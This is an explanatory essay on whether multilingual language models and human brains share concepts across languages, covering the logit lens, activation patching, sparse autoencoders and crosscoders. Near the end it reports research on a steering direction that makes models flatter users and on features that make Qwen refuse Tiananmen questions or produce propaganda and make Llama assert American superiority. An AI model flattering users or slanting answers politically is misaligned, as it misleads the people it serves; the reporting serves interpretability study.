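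Doshi and colleagues trained transformers on the invented languages and found that the representations of translated sentences were most alike in the middle layers, though never identical, because a network must also represent the lower-level details it needs to choose the next word. They found the same pattern when they trained a separate transformer on each language, as Zhou and colleagues had done with real languages. Similarity also increased with the number of levels the languages shared and with the amount of training text, which resembles Zhou's findings about syntactic distance and data. Zhou's CKA scores, however, varied little between layers, although their retrieval scores peaked in the middle.

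The theory distinguishes *similar* representations, which arrange the same items in the same shape, from *aligned* ones, which also use the same directions. Doshi and colleagues tested alignment by training a simple classifier to read a hidden symbol from a model's vectors for one language and then applying it to the other language. The classifier failed when the training text kept the languages apart, however much text there was. It worked when enough sentences mixed the two languages, and halving the share of mixed sentences doubled the amount of text needed. Zhou and colleagues needed a rotation because separate training had given their models similar shapes without aligning them. They used translated sentences to find which directions matched.

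A new prediction also held up on real text. Much of a layer's content comes from the layer before it, so subtracting everything that can be linearly predicted from the previous layer should leave the newly computed, more abstract part, which should be more similar across languages. In Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, this subtraction increased the similarity between English and Polish and between English and Romanian in most layers. This supports the idea that abstraction increases gradually, though the sentences came from translated proceedings of the European Parliament, whose speakers share much of their subject matter.

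The theory is limited as evidence for universalism because Doshi and colleagues derive it from the assumption that languages share their abstract levels. A relativist who thinks that languages also differ in some of their abstract categories could accept the mathematics and still expect less similarity between those languages.

Another assumption is that the rules in the invented languages never give the same pair of symbols to two different parents, so a reader who knows the rules can always recover the hidden symbol from a complete set of words. Real languages do not guarantee this. English, for example, uses "in" for both tight and loose placement. The assumption excludes this kind of ambiguity, which is the case that most interests relativists. The proof by Huh and colleagues has the same limitation.

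### Brains that heard the same story

Speakers of different languages can also serve as separately trained learners. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) used brain scans of 49 English, 35 Chinese and 28 or 29 French speakers (the paper gives both numbers) listening to *The Little Prince* in their own language. The recordings lasted about 95 minutes, and the researchers matched the three versions sentence by sentence, giving 1,649 sentences.

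They first compared three language models of the same design, each trained on one of the languages. They fitted a rotation on half the sentences and measured on the other half how well the rotated vectors correlated with the vectors for the translations. The average correlation was 0.115 higher than for untrained networks. This difference rose from 0.054 in the first layer to 0.154 in the later middle layers, then fell at the end. These figures are not comparable with Zhou's CKA, because they measure the match entry by entry and subtract a stricter baseline. The agreement above the baseline must come from training, but it is modest.

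They then fitted a formula for each listener that predicts activity at each point in the brain from the models' vectors for the words the listener was hearing. They fitted it on eight of the nine parts of the story and tested it on the remaining one. The formula for an English speaker, using the English model, also predicted the average activity of Chinese and French listeners at the corresponding sentences. Predictions were slightly worse across languages than within one, mainly in regions that process speech sounds. The formulas predicted well in nearly the same areas in both cases.

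Zada and colleagues concluded that speakers of different languages share much of the brain's representation of meaning, and attributed this to a shared world and similar ways of communicating. The listeners' similar human brains are at least as plausible a cause. Their brain activity may also reflect features of the story that have little to do with individual concepts, such as its tense moments, which occur at the same sentences in every version.

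In a related analysis, Zada and colleagues translated the English text into 55 other languages, processed every version with a multilingual model, and used each in place of a listener's own language to predict brain activity. Languages that the model represented as closer to the listener's own gave better predictions, so Germanic languages did better than others for English speakers. This suggests that differences between languages affect how well one can stand in for another, but part of the effect may come from the translations, which started from English, and part from the model, which learned all the languages together.

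The story favored agreement across languages, as Zada and colleagues acknowledge. It is a children's book in simple language, and professional translators worked to preserve its meaning. The listeners were mostly in their early twenties, and many of the Chinese and French participants had probably studied English at school, so they may not have learned fully separately either.

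## English inside multilingual language models

Zhou and colleagues compared models that had each learned a single language, but most large language models learn many languages together, mostly from English text. The training data for Meta's Llama-2, for example, contained about two trillion tokens, of which 89.7% were English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese. When such a model answers in Chinese, its concepts could come from Chinese text, from English text, or from what the two have in common. Researchers have looked at the model's middle layers to try to find out.

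### The logit lens

In a transformer, each token of the input has a vector, and every layer adds something to that vector. After the last layer, the model computes a score, or *logit*, for each word (or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. It does this by multiplying the entries of the token's vector by the matching entries of a stored vector for that word and adding up the products. It then gives a word with score s a probability of coming next equal to eˢ divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores.

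The vectors have the same length in every layer, so a researcher can apply this last step to a vector from the middle of the network and see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. The blogger Nostalgebraist proposed this method, called the *logit lens*, in 2020.

In an invented example, the vocabulary has four words: "flower", "stone" and their Mandarin translations, *hua* and *shi*. Each word's vector has three numbers. The first separates flowers from stones, the second separates English from Mandarin, and the third is unused.

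| Word | Stored vector | Score in a middle layer, where the model's vector is (3, 0, 4) | Probability | Score in a late layer, where the model's vector is (3, −2, 0) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flower | (2, 1, 0) | 6 | 95% | 4 | 5% |
| *hua* | (1, −2, 0) | 3 | 5% | 7 | 95% |
| stone | (−2, 1, 0) | −6 | under 1% | −8 | under 1% |
| *shi* | (−1, −2, 0) | −3 | under 1% | 1 | under 1% |

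The middle-layer vector has 0 in the position for language, so it favors neither English nor Mandarin. The lens still displays "flower" because the English word has a larger first number than *hua*. The 4 in the third position doesn't affect any score, so the lens doesn't show it. Later layers could still use it, for instance to track the language the user asked for.

### From *fleur* to *hua* by way of "flower"

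Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the lens to Llama-2 in *Do Llamas Work in English?* One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave *fleur* for the model to translate. The last layer produced the correct answer, *hua*, but the lens showed "flower" in the middle layers.

To measure this, they chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have a single-token English translation, so that they could read the probability of both words at every layer. The model had to translate words, repeat a Chinese word, or fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. The table shows how the largest version, with 80 layers, translated into Chinese. Uncertainty is measured in bits, with a maximum of about 15. The last column compares how close the model's vector is to the stored word vectors with how close a typical word's vector is to the others.

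| Layers | Language the lens displays | Uncertainty about the next word | Closeness to word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | None in particular | About 14 bits | About 20% |
| 41–70 | English | 1 to 2 bits | About 20% |
| 71–80 | Chinese | Low | Rises to 30% |

In Wendler and colleagues' interpretation, the early layers assemble the input's meaning, and the middle layers work in a "concept space" mostly separate from the directions that represent words. English words lie closer to this space than Chinese ones because the model saw so much English in training, so the lens displays English. The last layers convert the concept into a Chinese word. On this account, the model's internal language is "not English but concepts", though the concepts are biased toward English.

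The low values in the last column support this interpretation. If the middle layers simply held the English word "flower", their vectors should lie much closer to the stored word vectors than they do.

How the vocabulary splits words into tokens also affects what the lens shows. All the Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian ones. When the task was only to repeat a word, English still appeared first for the European languages, but for Chinese it appeared at the same time as the Chinese word or later. English may therefore appear first partly because many words in other languages have no single token.

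### Other models and other mixtures

If English appears in the middle layers because of the training data, training on a different mix of languages should change which language appears there. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* with three models of the same size. They used 166 words that are written with different characters in Chinese and Japanese, because the two languages share many characters and the lens output could otherwise be ambiguous.

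| Model | Training text | Middle layers when answering in Japanese | When answering in Chinese | When answering in French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English | English | English |
| Swallow | Llama-2 plus 100 billion tokens, 90% Japanese | English and Japanese | Mainly English, some Japanese | Mainly English, some Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 300 billion tokens, half English and half Japanese | Mainly Japanese | Mainly Japanese | Mainly English |

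English has no special status in the design of these multilingual models. LLM-jp displays whichever of its two main languages is closer to the language of the answer.

Training on many languages weakens the pattern without removing it. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) examined Aya-23, which Cohere trained on a more balanced mixture of 23 languages. When the model translated from English to Chinese, its later middle layers displayed words from several languages, including Japanese, which was neither the input nor the output language. English was still the strongest, but it was also the input language, so this example cannot show how much of its strength came from training. A version of Llama-2 with extra Chinese training displayed mostly Chinese on the same task, despite the English input.

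In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) extended the analysis from single words to whole sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. They checked whether the English equivalent of each word a model wrote had appeared in the lens. In Mandarin, it had for 71% of words in Google's Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya-23. Gemma 2 is the least multilingual of the four and Aya-23 the most. Nouns and verbs often passed through English, but in Llama 3.1 and Aya-23, words such as "the" and "of" seldom did.

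Schut and colleagues also tested whether English affects the output by steering the models toward a topic. To steer toward love, for example, they subtracted a model's internal state for "hate" from its state for "love" and added the difference while the model wrote. They counted steering as successful if the sentence contained the intended word and still made sense. Vectors computed from English text worked best, even compared with vectors from the language the model was writing in. They argued that vectors from every language should work about equally well if the space were universal, and concluded that the models choose their content words in a space centered on English.

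That argument overlooks the simpler possibility that English examples give a cleaner estimate of a direction all the model's languages share, because a model trained on far more English probably represents English sentences more precisely. Consistent with this, vectors for the same topic from different languages were quite similar. Schut and colleagues also blended the model's state for a question about the capital of Canada in English with its state for the same question in another language. This mainly changed the language of the answers, which stayed about as accurate.

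### Layer studies from 2026

*LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen-3 with BLOOM on test questions in English and five other languages. Under the lens, English dominated in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 until about layer 55, whatever the language of the question. In BLOOM, English never reached a probability of 10%.

Yet in the middle layers, both models represented a question and its translation almost identically. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was 0.97 to 0.99 in BLOOM. In Qwen-3 it ranged from just under 0.9 for English and Hindi to 0.99 for English and French. A model can apparently represent different languages similarly even if the lens never displays English. However, averaged vectors from one model can be very similar even for unrelated texts, and Tamo and colleagues report no shuffled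 baseline to check for this. BLOOM also answered few of the questions correctly, so its middle layers may not process them as Qwen-3's do.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used activation patching to find when a model determines the language of its answer and when it determines the content. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the model's state at the last token of the successful prompt into the unsuccessful run, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied states from prompts about other sentences.

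In Gemma 3, which has 34 layers, copying a state at layer 15 or 16 switched the output to English. This worked equally well whether the state came from the same sentence or a different one, so the state at that depth carried a language but no particular content. From layer 17 onward, a state from the same sentence worked better. Similarly, on multiple-choice questions, accuracy with a state from the same question rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, but with a state from another question it stayed near 25%, the level of guessing. Closely related languages such as Ukrainian and Russian separated only around layer 24, and copying a state there rarely switched the output from one to the other. Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5 went through the same stages in the same order, at different depths.

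The early signal that Qian and Scherrer describe as an English default may instead reflect the request in the prompts, because the copied states came from prompts that asked for a translation into English. Their map of layers also groups English with other widely used Latin-alphabet languages. The result still shows that the language of the answer and its content enter the model's state separately. The copied states put 76% to 97% of outputs into English, but the matching features from a sparse autoencoder left the output language unchanged, which is a reason not to rely on one method.

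### Translation, neutral concepts or English boundaries

Three explanations could account for the word "flower" appearing in the middle layers. The model may translate its input into English, work with the English word, and translate the result into Chinese. It may use concepts that belong to no language, and the lens displays them as English words, as in the invented example. Or each concept may have the same representation for every input language but have the boundaries of an English word.

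*Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments that help to distinguish translation from language-neutral concepts. In one, the researchers asked Llama-2 to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. They replaced its state at the last token with the state from a prompt to translate "book" from German to Italian. They repeated this at each layer.

| Layer where they replaced the state | Llama-2's answer |
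|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

In layers 12 to 16, the copied state changed the language but not the concept. The model therefore stores the two separately, and the language appears in earlier layers than the concept, as in the models that Qian and Scherrer tested. However, this would also happen if the concept were an English word that the model later translated into the language the prompt required.

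The other experiment is more informative. The researchers averaged the model's representations of "book" from prompts in several languages and inserted the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt in place of "lemon". If each language had its own concept of a book, the model should be unable to use the average. If the model had already turned every word into the English "book", averaging should make little difference. If each representation combined a shared concept with traces of its own language, averaging should partly cancel the traces and improve the translation.

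Averaging a concept's representation across languages improved translation in a diverse set of models, including Aya-23 and Gemma 2. Llama-2 could also define the averaged concept. Dumas and colleagues conclude that the models use concepts independent of any language. This makes internal translation into English less likely but doesn't rule it out, because averaging could also cancel errors in a series of English translations. Together with the distance between the middle layers and the word vectors, and the BLOOM results, the evidence favors language-neutral concepts over translation.

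Neither experiment tests whether those concepts have English boundaries. Wendler and colleagues selected Chinese words with a single-token English equivalent, which left little room for the two languages to divide things differently. Dumas and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched any translation listed in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary. They did this to avoid penalizing synonyms, such as the three French words for a shop, but it also hides distinctions that English lacks.

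### Older and younger brothers

Mandarin has no everyday word for "brother" in general. An older brother is *gege* and a younger one is *didi*. Japanese makes the same distinction, with *ani* for an older brother and *otōto* for a younger one. The three explanations make different predictions about how a model trained mostly on English would translate these words from Japanese to Mandarin. No experiment described so far has tested these predictions.

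| Test | Translation into English | Neutral concepts | English boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word that the lens displays in the middle layers | "brother" | "brother" | "brother" |
| Translating *ani* and *otōto* | Confuses *gege* and *didi* | Both correct | Both correct if age survives as a separate detail |
| Copying the middle-layer state for *otōto* into the run for *ani* | Little change | *Gege* becomes *didi* | *Gege* becomes *didi* if age survives |
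| Distance between *gege* and *didi*, compared with a model trained mostly on Chinese | Almost none | About the same | Smaller |

The lens doesn't help here because it displays "brother" in every case. Correct translations would be evidence against a detour through the single word "brother", but not against one through "older brother", which the lens might display as "older" or "elder".

Distinguishing neutral concepts from English boundaries is harder, because an English speaker who has learned Mandarin also uses *gege* and *didi* correctly. The difference would appear when the input doesn't state who is older. For example, a story in Chinese could mention two brothers' birth years and then change the subject. To call one of them the other's brother, a Mandarin speaker has to know who is older, much as a Tzeltal speaker has to know which way is uphill. A model with English boundaries would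 be less likely to work out the order. Researchers could train a simple classifier to predict the order from the model's middle layers, then do the same for a model trained mainly on Chinese and compare the results.

Some findings fit the idea that models apply English concept boundaries in other languages. GPT-4 uses both Russian words for blue but puts the border between them in the wrong place, and GPT-4o follows the English convention for "in front" when it answers in Hausa. Both results concern only the models' answers, so the errors could arise in the last layers, where the model turns a concept into a word.

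Zhong and colleagues asked three models in Japanese for the month in which the Japanese school year starts, which is April. Llama-2's middle layers favored "nine", for September, when American schools usually begin. "Four" appeared only near the end, so a user would have seen the correct answer. In Swallow, "nine" appeared in a single layer, and in LLM-jp it did not appear at all. This is only one question, and it tests a fact about schools, not the boundary of a concept. But it shows that the middle layers can contain something specific to English-speaking countries, which a purely neutral concept of a school year would not.

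### Whether the language of the prompt changes the answer

A relativist would predict that a model reasons differently in different languages. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Under the Shadow of Babel*, tested this with 400 short chains of cause and effect, each in English and Chinese. In one chain, a toaster heats up, bread toasts and an aroma spreads. The model has to name the final result. Each chain also came in reverse order, with the final result first. Reversed chains are common in English and rare in Chinese.

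Wang and colleagues mainly studied Qwen1.5-1.8B, a small model from Alibaba. It did about equally well in English and Chinese when the cause came first. When the effect came first, its accuracy fell slightly in English and sharply in Chinese. The reason may lie in its attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each word draws on earlier ones. In Chinese, the model gave most weight to the opening phrase, as if that had to be the cause. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for this model and five larger ones.

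| Model | English, cause first | English, reversed | Chinese, cause first | Chinese, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 91.0 | 88.5 | 91.2 | 76.8 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 93.2 | 95.5 | 93.5 | 95.5 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 96.8 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.5 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 92.8 | 90.5 | 91.8 | 94.0 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 95.5 | 97.0 | 92.2 | 96.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 95.8 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 81.5 |

None of the larger Qwen models lost accuracy in Chinese when the order was reversed, so these results don't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that models internalize the reasoning habits of each language. The only fall among them was about two points, for the 32B model in English, where reversed chains are common. The effect seems to arise because small models, or models with less Chinese training, handle an unusual sentence pattern poorly. It is also an effect of word order rather than of concepts. When the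 small model answered correctly in both languages, its internal states for the English and Chinese versions were very similar.

Tamo and colleagues found that the language of the instructions also matters in Qwen-3. When multiple-choice questions and their instructions were both in a language such as Hindi or Japanese, the model got 52% right. When only the instructions were in English, it got 61% right, but only 8% of its responses were in the language of the question. Since the model did better when it was free to answer in English, the gap suggests a difference in skill between languages rather than different ideas about the subject.

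The researchers then trained only the last two layers, which hold about 5% of the parameters, on correct examples in each language. With English instructions, nearly all responses were then in the language of the question, and accuracy rose to 74%. The training examples included written-out reasoning, which may explain part of the gain in accuracy. The untrained middle layers still represented the languages as similarly as before, so researchers can change the language of the response by adjusting the last layers, without altering the concepts.

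Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, changed only the language in which a model reasons before it answers. They gave four reasoning models 100 open-ended questions in English and set the reasoning language by starting each model's reasoning with a translation of "Okay, the user is asking". The final answer was always in English. Each model answered every question 15 times per language, and a program counted how many of the 15 answers were really different.

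| Model | Distinct answers, reasoning in English | Distinct answers, average of 14 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.6% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 26.2% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.0% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 38.3% | 46.0% |

In Qwen3-8B, the number of distinct answers out of 15 rose from about four to more than five. Answer quality, as rated by another model, fell by only one or two points out of 100 on average. The increase in distinct answers was larger for languages whose internal representations were further from those of English. Using a different language for each of the 15 answers increased the variety even more.

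The language a model reasons in evidently affects its answers, but more varied answers need not reflect different concepts. A model that is less fluent in a language may be less sure how to continue, and so give more scattered answers. The differences between languages fit this explanation fairly well. In the DeepSeek model, reasoning in Norwegian and Danish gave about 52% distinct answers, while reasoning in Chinese gave only 41%. If the variety came from cultural distance, Chinese should have differed more from English than Norwegian did. However, these Chinese-made models were probably trained on a lot of Chinese text.

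Xu and Zhang also report that mixing languages produced answers with more cultural knowledge and a wider range of values than sampling in English, making the model's choices more random, or asking directly for variety. This result is harder to attribute to poor fluency, because random errors would not reliably add correct knowledge about other cultures. It suggests that the language a model reasons in makes some of what it has learned easier to retrieve, as relativists have claimed about people. To test whether the concepts themselves change, researchers would have to hold the knowledge constant and ask the model to sort the same items into categories while reasoning in different languages.

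## Features found in one language or model and sought in another

The logit lens can't show a concept that has no word of its own in the model's vocabulary. Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem by learning a dictionary of features directly from the model's internal vectors. Researchers can then check whether a feature that responds to English text also responds to its French translation, whether it reappears when they repeat the analysis, and whether another model has a counterpart.

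### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on vectors from one layer of a language model. Its encoder turns a vector x into a much longer list z of *activations*, one for each feature in the dictionary:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either inactive or active to some positive degree. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector:

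x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction of one feature. The rebuilt vector x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to make this loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalizes activations, which pushes the autoencoder to describe each vector with few active features. λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by learning longer directions and smaller activations.

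In an invented example, a model represents each sentence by two numbers, and the autoencoder's dictionary has three features: "water" with the direction (1, 0), "cold" with (0, 1) and "ice" with (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can exactly rebuild the vector for a sentence about ice, (3, 4), from 3 units of "water" and 4 of "cold", with a penalty of 7λ, or from 5 units of "ice", with a penalty of 5λ. The loss is therefore lower with a separate feature for ice. But if ice were rare in the training text and the dictionary were small, the dictionary might include a more common concept instead, and the autoencoder would rebuild sentences about ice from "water" and "cold". The features therefore depend on the training text and the size of the dictionary as well as on the model.

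Many newer autoencoders use a design called TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations, setting the rest to zero. With either design, researchers have to name the features afterwards by examining the text that activates each one most.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a request for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features across all layers. This relative of the sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce what the model's neurons compute. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the answer.

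The circuits for English, French and Chinese were very similar. Features for small size became active at the word "small", *petit* or *xiao*, and features for opposites became active at the end of the prompt. Together they activated features that promote words for "large". Other features tracked the language of the prompt, partly from its opening quotation mark, and determined the language of the model's answer.

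To check that the model really works this way, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one group of features and activated another in its place.

| Features suppressed | Features activated instead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | Synonyms, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Small size | Heat, from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
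| The prompt's language | Another language | The same answer in the other language |

The features for synonyms and heat came from English prompts, yet they worked in French and Chinese. This is good evidence that the model uses some of the same internal parts for all three languages. However, the synonym swap needed six times the features' normal activation, which is far outside the model's usual range.

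The overlap was also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues grouped 27 features as multilingual. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 contributed enough to remain in the simplified circuit for every language.

They measured overlap more broadly with paragraphs on many topics and Claude's translations of them into French and Chinese. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active on both versions by the number active on at least one. If 60 features are active on the English paragraph, 50 on the French one and 30 on both, then 80 are active on at least one, and the overlap is 30/80, or 0.375. They used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while features in the middle layers were more often shared.

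According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. The difference between the models was especially large for Chinese paired with English or French, which use a different script. Anthropic concludes that sharing increases with scale, but two models are little evidence of a trend. The larger model may simply have learned Chinese better. Each model also needs its own feature dictionary, and a dictionary with finer-grained features could show less overlap.

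The features that promote "large" still generally had a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its counterparts in other languages, which depended more on features for producing a word in a particular language. The features that detect an English quotation mark worked mostly by suppressing other features that would have held back the English answer. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model's concepts are multilingual and that English is its default output. This fits Wendler and colleagues' account of Llama-2.

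The experiment doesn't show whether the shared concepts follow the boundaries of English words, because "small" and "large" have close counterparts in all three languages. French *petit* can also mean "short" when it describes a person, and the English opposite of "short" is then "tall", but a prompt that gives the word without context doesn't test this difference. The cases are also selected successes, since Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

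### Features that respond to one language

Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) reported features for abstract grammatical concepts that several languages share. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, cite that work but look for features specific to one language. They used text in 15 languages and autoencoders with 131,000 features for each layer of Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B model.

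A feature qualified if it was active on more than 10% of the tokens in one language and in at least 98% of the example texts. The share of tokens it was active on also had to be less than half as large in every other language. Of about two million features, 540 qualified, mostly in the middle and late layers. Features that nine or more languages shared were concentrated in the early and middle layers.

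When Andrylie and colleagues suppressed a language's features, the model got worse at predicting text in that language, while its predictions in other languages changed relatively little. Activating the features could shift the model's output toward that language. Counting which language's features were active also identified the language of a text about as well as fastText, a standard language-identification tool.

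We can learn little about concepts from these features, though, because the search conditions admit only features that are active almost constantly. One of the English features responded to the fillers and hesitations of conversation, and another to the numbers, punctuation and conjunctions of formal writing. A feature for the Russian category *goluboy* would be active in only a small share of Russian sentences, so this search would have missed it. Therefore, 540 is not the number of concepts that only one language has, and the other features are not necessarily universal.

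### The same model analyzed twice

A feature that appears in several languages may still be partly a product of the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by repeatedly training autoencoders on the same language model, with the same text in the same order. Only the *random seed*, which sets the autoencoder's random starting values, differed.

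The features of an autoencoder have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired each feature in one dictionary with one in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

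By this standard, two autoencoders for the small language model Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, using autoencoders with 131,000 features each, the figure was 30%. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Most features matched either closely or hardly at all, so the exact threshold matters less than it might seem.

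One recurring feature responded to adverbs of frequency such as "often" and "sometimes". Another, which responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had no counterpart in the other dictionary. A language model given a description of this second feature scored 0.87 out of 1 at picking out the texts that activate it. A researcher who found the feature would see a clear and specific concept, with no sign that a different seed would have produced something else.

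Philosophers use Plato's image of carving nature at its joints to describe categories that reflect the structure of the world. Seed dependence limits which features could be such categories. The two autoencoders analyzed the same model, so if the structure of the world or of the model were enough to fix a feature, both dictionaries should contain it. A feature that appears in only one of them must owe its exact form partly to the random start. A feature that appears in both doesn't necessarily reflect the structure of the world, because it could also recur due to the model's design or its English training text.

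Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's internal space, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses. They trace this to the loss function, which has many solutions that no small adjustment can improve, so different starting points lead to different dictionaries.

Defenders reply that the instability depends on the design of the autoencoder. Earlier studies of GPT-2 that used smaller dictionaries and a penalty on activations found that over 90% of features recurred. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement with the penalty than with TopK, and agreement rose with longer training. But agreement fell as the dictionaries grew, and researchers need larger dictionaries to find finer concepts.

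*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely each feature is to reappear in a new autoencoder. Features that reappeared carried most of the information needed to rebuild the model's vectors and preserve its predictions. Unstable features each had little effect, and most responded to rare details of wording. These results suggest that many of the features that fail to recur are unimportant.

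Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features in different runs fall within the same regions of the model's internal space, even when no two of them match. For example, one autoencoder might learn three features with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another learns (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔). No feature in the first set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any in the second, so Paulo and Belrose would count none as shared. Yet combinations of either set can produce every vector in the same three-dimensional space.

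The answer supports the region but weakens the case for the individual feature. If several sets of directions describe the region equally well, naming one direction picks out only one of several possible ways to divide it. Jenner and colleagues raised the same problem about the temperature and speed of a gear. Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable, reproducible dictionary by pooling features from several seeds, but that doesn't show that its divisions are the only good ones.

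Features can also match only because the autoencoders that found them shared settings. Paulo and Belrose describe a study that matched features between adjacent layers of Google's Gemma 2. They later learned that the autoencoders for those layers had all started from the same random seed, and they think the positive result probably depended on this.

### One dictionary for two models

Researchers can look for universal features with a *crosscoder*, which learns one dictionary for two models at once. If they instead trained a separate autoencoder on each model and matched the results, seed dependence would make even identical models look different. To train a crosscoder, researchers run the same text through both models and collect a pair of vectors at each point. The crosscoder turns each pair into a single list of activations, then rebuilds each model's vector from that list. Each feature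 therefore has one activation and two directions, one for each model.

If a feature's direction in model A is d_A and its direction in model B is d_B, its relative length in A is

R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

A feature with length 4 in A and 1 in B has R = 0.8. An R of 0.5 means the feature matters equally in both models, and a value near 1 suggests it is specific to A.

Standard crosscoders are poor at finding features that belong to one model, because training favors shared features, which reduce the error for both models. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model tended to activate very often and mix several meanings, probably because they competed with shared features for limited space. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* also reports "fundamental issues" in how crosscoders mark features as specific to one model.

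Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved part of the crosscoder's dictionary for each model. In their main comparison, 90% of the features could serve both models, 5% only model A and 5% only model B. They tested the design on artificial data, where they knew which concepts only one model had. The design found more of those concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it generally also wrongly labeled more features as exclusive to one model.

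The researchers set these percentages in advance, so the 90% does not measure how much two models have in common. A feature in the shared part is also weak evidence of a shared concept, because both models received the same text. Usama and Chang found that even untrained networks agree to some extent when given the same input.

Jiralerspong and Bricken ran a better test of whether features correspond across models. They started with a steering direction that makes Meta's Llama-3.1-8B flatter the user. They obtained it without a crosscoder, and it did not closely match any feature in the crosscoder's dictionary (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38). To translate the direction for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, they found the 10 shared features closest to it in Llama and averaged those features' directions in Qwen, giving more weight to the closer ones. Adding the resulting direction to Qwen made it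 flatter the user in much the same way.

The two models therefore have corresponding directions for this behavior, even though different companies built them. But both are chat assistants that probably learned from much of the same web text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the directions correspond because of shared training data or because both models converged on the structure of the world.

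### Political features in Chinese and American models

Jiralerspong and Bricken used their crosscoder mainly to look for differences between models. They trained it on 100 million pairs of vectors from the middle layers of Llama and Qwen, using equal amounts of web text and chat conversations. Because the models divide text into tokens differently (one might keep "1989" whole while the other splits it into "198" and "9"), the researchers matched stretches of text and compared the vectors at the end of each one.

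In the part reserved for Qwen, the researchers found a feature they call "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Suppressing the feature made it answer more truthfully, and amplifying the feature made it produce propaganda. Narrower features concerned the status of Taiwan and Hong Kong and the accusation that China uses loans as a "debt trap". In the part reserved for Llama, they found a feature for "American exceptionalism". Amplifying it made the model assert American superiority.

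Jiralerspong and Bricken checked these features in three ways:

- **Transfer.** They trained a separate linear map from one model's vectors to the other's, used it to translate each feature, and steered both models. Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were, and a feature received the highest exclusivity score, 5, if the effects were completely different. All the political features scored 5.
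- **Steering on 30 prompts.** Amplifying each main feature strengthened the political slant in its own model and had almost no effect in the other. It did so even when the questions concerned other countries, so the features were not general ones for propaganda or national pride.
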